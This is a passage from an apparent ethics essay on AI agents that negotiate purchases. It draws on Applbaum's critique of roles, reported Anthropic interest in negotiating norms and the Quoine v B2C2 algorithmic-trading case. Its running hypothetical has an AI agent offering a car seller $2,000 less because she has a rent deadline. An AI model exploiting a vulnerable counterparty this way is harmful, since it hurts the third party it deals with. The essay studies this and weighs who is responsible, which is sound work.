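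Arthur Applbaum, a political philosopher who published a book on the ethics of adversarial professions in 1999, objects that a role can't ordinarily make it permissible to do what would otherwise be wrong. A lawyer who misleads someone still misleads them, even if she calls it zealous advocacy. If it would be wrong for the buyer to profit from the woman's deadline, he can't make it permissible by appointing someone to do it for him.

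One could reply that a system of roles sometimes has a justification that private arrangements lack. A lawyer may defend a man she believes is guilty, because otherwise the state could too easily convict the innocent. But this justification depends on the rest of the system, including the prosecutor and the judge. The car seller has no advocate and nobody checks the price, so nobody else has the job of looking after her. The appeal to roles would be more convincing if she had an equally good agent and no deadline.

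On 18 October 2026, the Financial Times' *Anthropic turns to lawyers to help AI agents strike deals* reported that Anthropic had been talking to law firms about these questions. The newspaper's two unnamed sources, as relayed by NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?*, said that Anthropic wants to understand how lawyers represent their clients while honouring fair outcomes. The company is looking for "negotiating norms" for agents whose users have conflicting interests. Anthropic declined to comment.

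According to Clubic, one of the sources said the company is considering when an agent should go back to its user during a negotiation. The other described a document that the user would sign to confirm the agent's task and the rules it must follow. Clubic compares this to the French law of mandate, under which someone acting for another person may not exceed the powers that person gave them.

A signed document would protect the buyer from an agent that exceeds his orders. It wouldn't protect the seller if he ordered the agent to pay as little as possible, though it would make that order harder to deny. He might also ask the agent for less if he had to spell out the rules, since people who wrote rules for the die-roll program asked for less than those who turned a dial. Requiring the agent to consult the buyer could help the seller more. If it had to tell him that she seems to have a deadline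 and ask whether to use it, he could no longer benefit from not knowing about the deadline.

Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön* reports that Anthropic's researchers have also compared AI agents to American stockbrokers, who must seek the best available price for their clients and pass licensing exams. Those rules protect the client, so an agent that obeyed them perfectly might still pay the car seller $4,500.

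### The programmer's state of mind

The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) shows how a court can look for knowledge when software makes the deal. B2C2 traded cryptocurrencies with a program that one of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had largely designed. He gave the program a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether to use if it found too few prices on an exchange to work from. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin per ether.

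In April 2017 Quoine, which ran the exchange, changed some passwords and accidentally cut off outside data to its own pricing program, which normally made about 98% of the trades that kept the market supplied with prices. Six days later, the exchange's system automatically bought ether at B2C2's fallback price on behalf of two traders who had borrowed ether. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth roughly 12 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

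Quoine argued that the traders had made a mistake that invalidated the contracts. That defence depended on what B2C2 knew, but no person at B2C2 had taken part in the trades, so the majority looked to the programmer's state of mind. According to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading*, the test was whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only someone acting under a mistake would ever accept the program's offer, and whether he had acted to take advantage of that. The court considered what he knew from when he wrote the program until the parties made the contract, and it rejected Quoine's defence.

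We could adapt this test to exploitation by asking whether the person who set up an agent knew that only someone in trouble would accept its offers. The adapted test would count against the buyer who offers $4,500 for every car worth $7,600, since owners who aren't in a hurry would refuse.

The test is harder to apply to an agent that adjusts its offers as it learns about each seller. B2C2's program was deterministic (it always gave the same output for the same input), and the court treated this as significant. Boonen could work out what his program would do in an empty market, but the developer of a language model can't list in advance the offers the model will make to every seller. Boonen was also a director of the company that profited, so the court didn't have to choose between a user, a firm and a developer who each knew different things.

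### When nobody seems to be to blame

Each party to the car sale has an excuse. The buyer didn't know about the deadline, the firm didn't choose the price, the developer couldn't predict the conversation, and perhaps nobody can blame software. Philosophers call such a case a responsibility gap. Reid and colleagues warn that interactions between agents can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can address, but this sale involves only one agent, and the firm that runs the agent could quickly change its rules.

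People can also be to blame for things they didn't foresee. Someone who lets an aggressive dog off its lead in a park needn't know which child it will bite to be at fault. Before releasing its agent, the firm could have it bargain with a thousand invented sellers who all have the same car, and give half of them an urgent bill to pay. If the agent offers those sellers $2,000 less on average than the others, the firm knows what to expect. If the firm doesn't run such a test, its ignorance is a poor excuse. The buyer can't run one, but he can read the agent's messages before he accepts a price.

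Negligence doesn't cover every case. The firm might test its agent thoroughly and find nothing wrong, and the agent might still take advantage of one seller in a way nobody had reason to expect. Perhaps nobody is to blame for the sale, but the buyer still has the money. Malmqvist and Szigeti think that even the innocent son arguably acquires a duty to redress the exploitation once he learns where his money came from. Similarly, if a bank mistakenly pays someone else's wages into my account, I can't keep them once I find out, even though I did nothing wrong. But the seller agreed to her price, unlike the person whose wages I received. If Ferguson is right that valid consent cancels the wrong of an unfair deal, the buyer may owe her nothing.

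What the buyer should do also depends on when he learns about the rent. Suppose the agent tells him before the sale that the seller has to pay it by Friday and will probably take $4,500. If he approves the offer, he knows about her deadline and gains from the sale, so it is no different from a sale in which he haggled himself.

If he finds out on Thursday evening, after agreeing on the price but before paying, he can still offer her $7,600. The car is worth $7,800 to him, so he would gain $200 by buying it. But if the firm charged him its $310 fee for a saving he had given up, he would lose $110 overall. The firm should therefore cancel the fee. It also has its own reason to do so, since it profits from the same deadline.

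If he reads the messages a month later, he can send her his $2,790 and ask the firm to send her its $310. A buyer who had no reason to suspect anything owes her at most what he gained, even if she has meanwhile lost her job because she couldn't afford another car. If he had told the agent to look for desperate sellers, he might owe her something for the lost job as well.

He might also read the messages and keep the money. On Ferguson's account, keeping it wouldn't turn him into an exploiter after the fact. But if he then sends the same agent, with the same instructions, to buy another car, he can't say he had no idea how it would treat the next seller.
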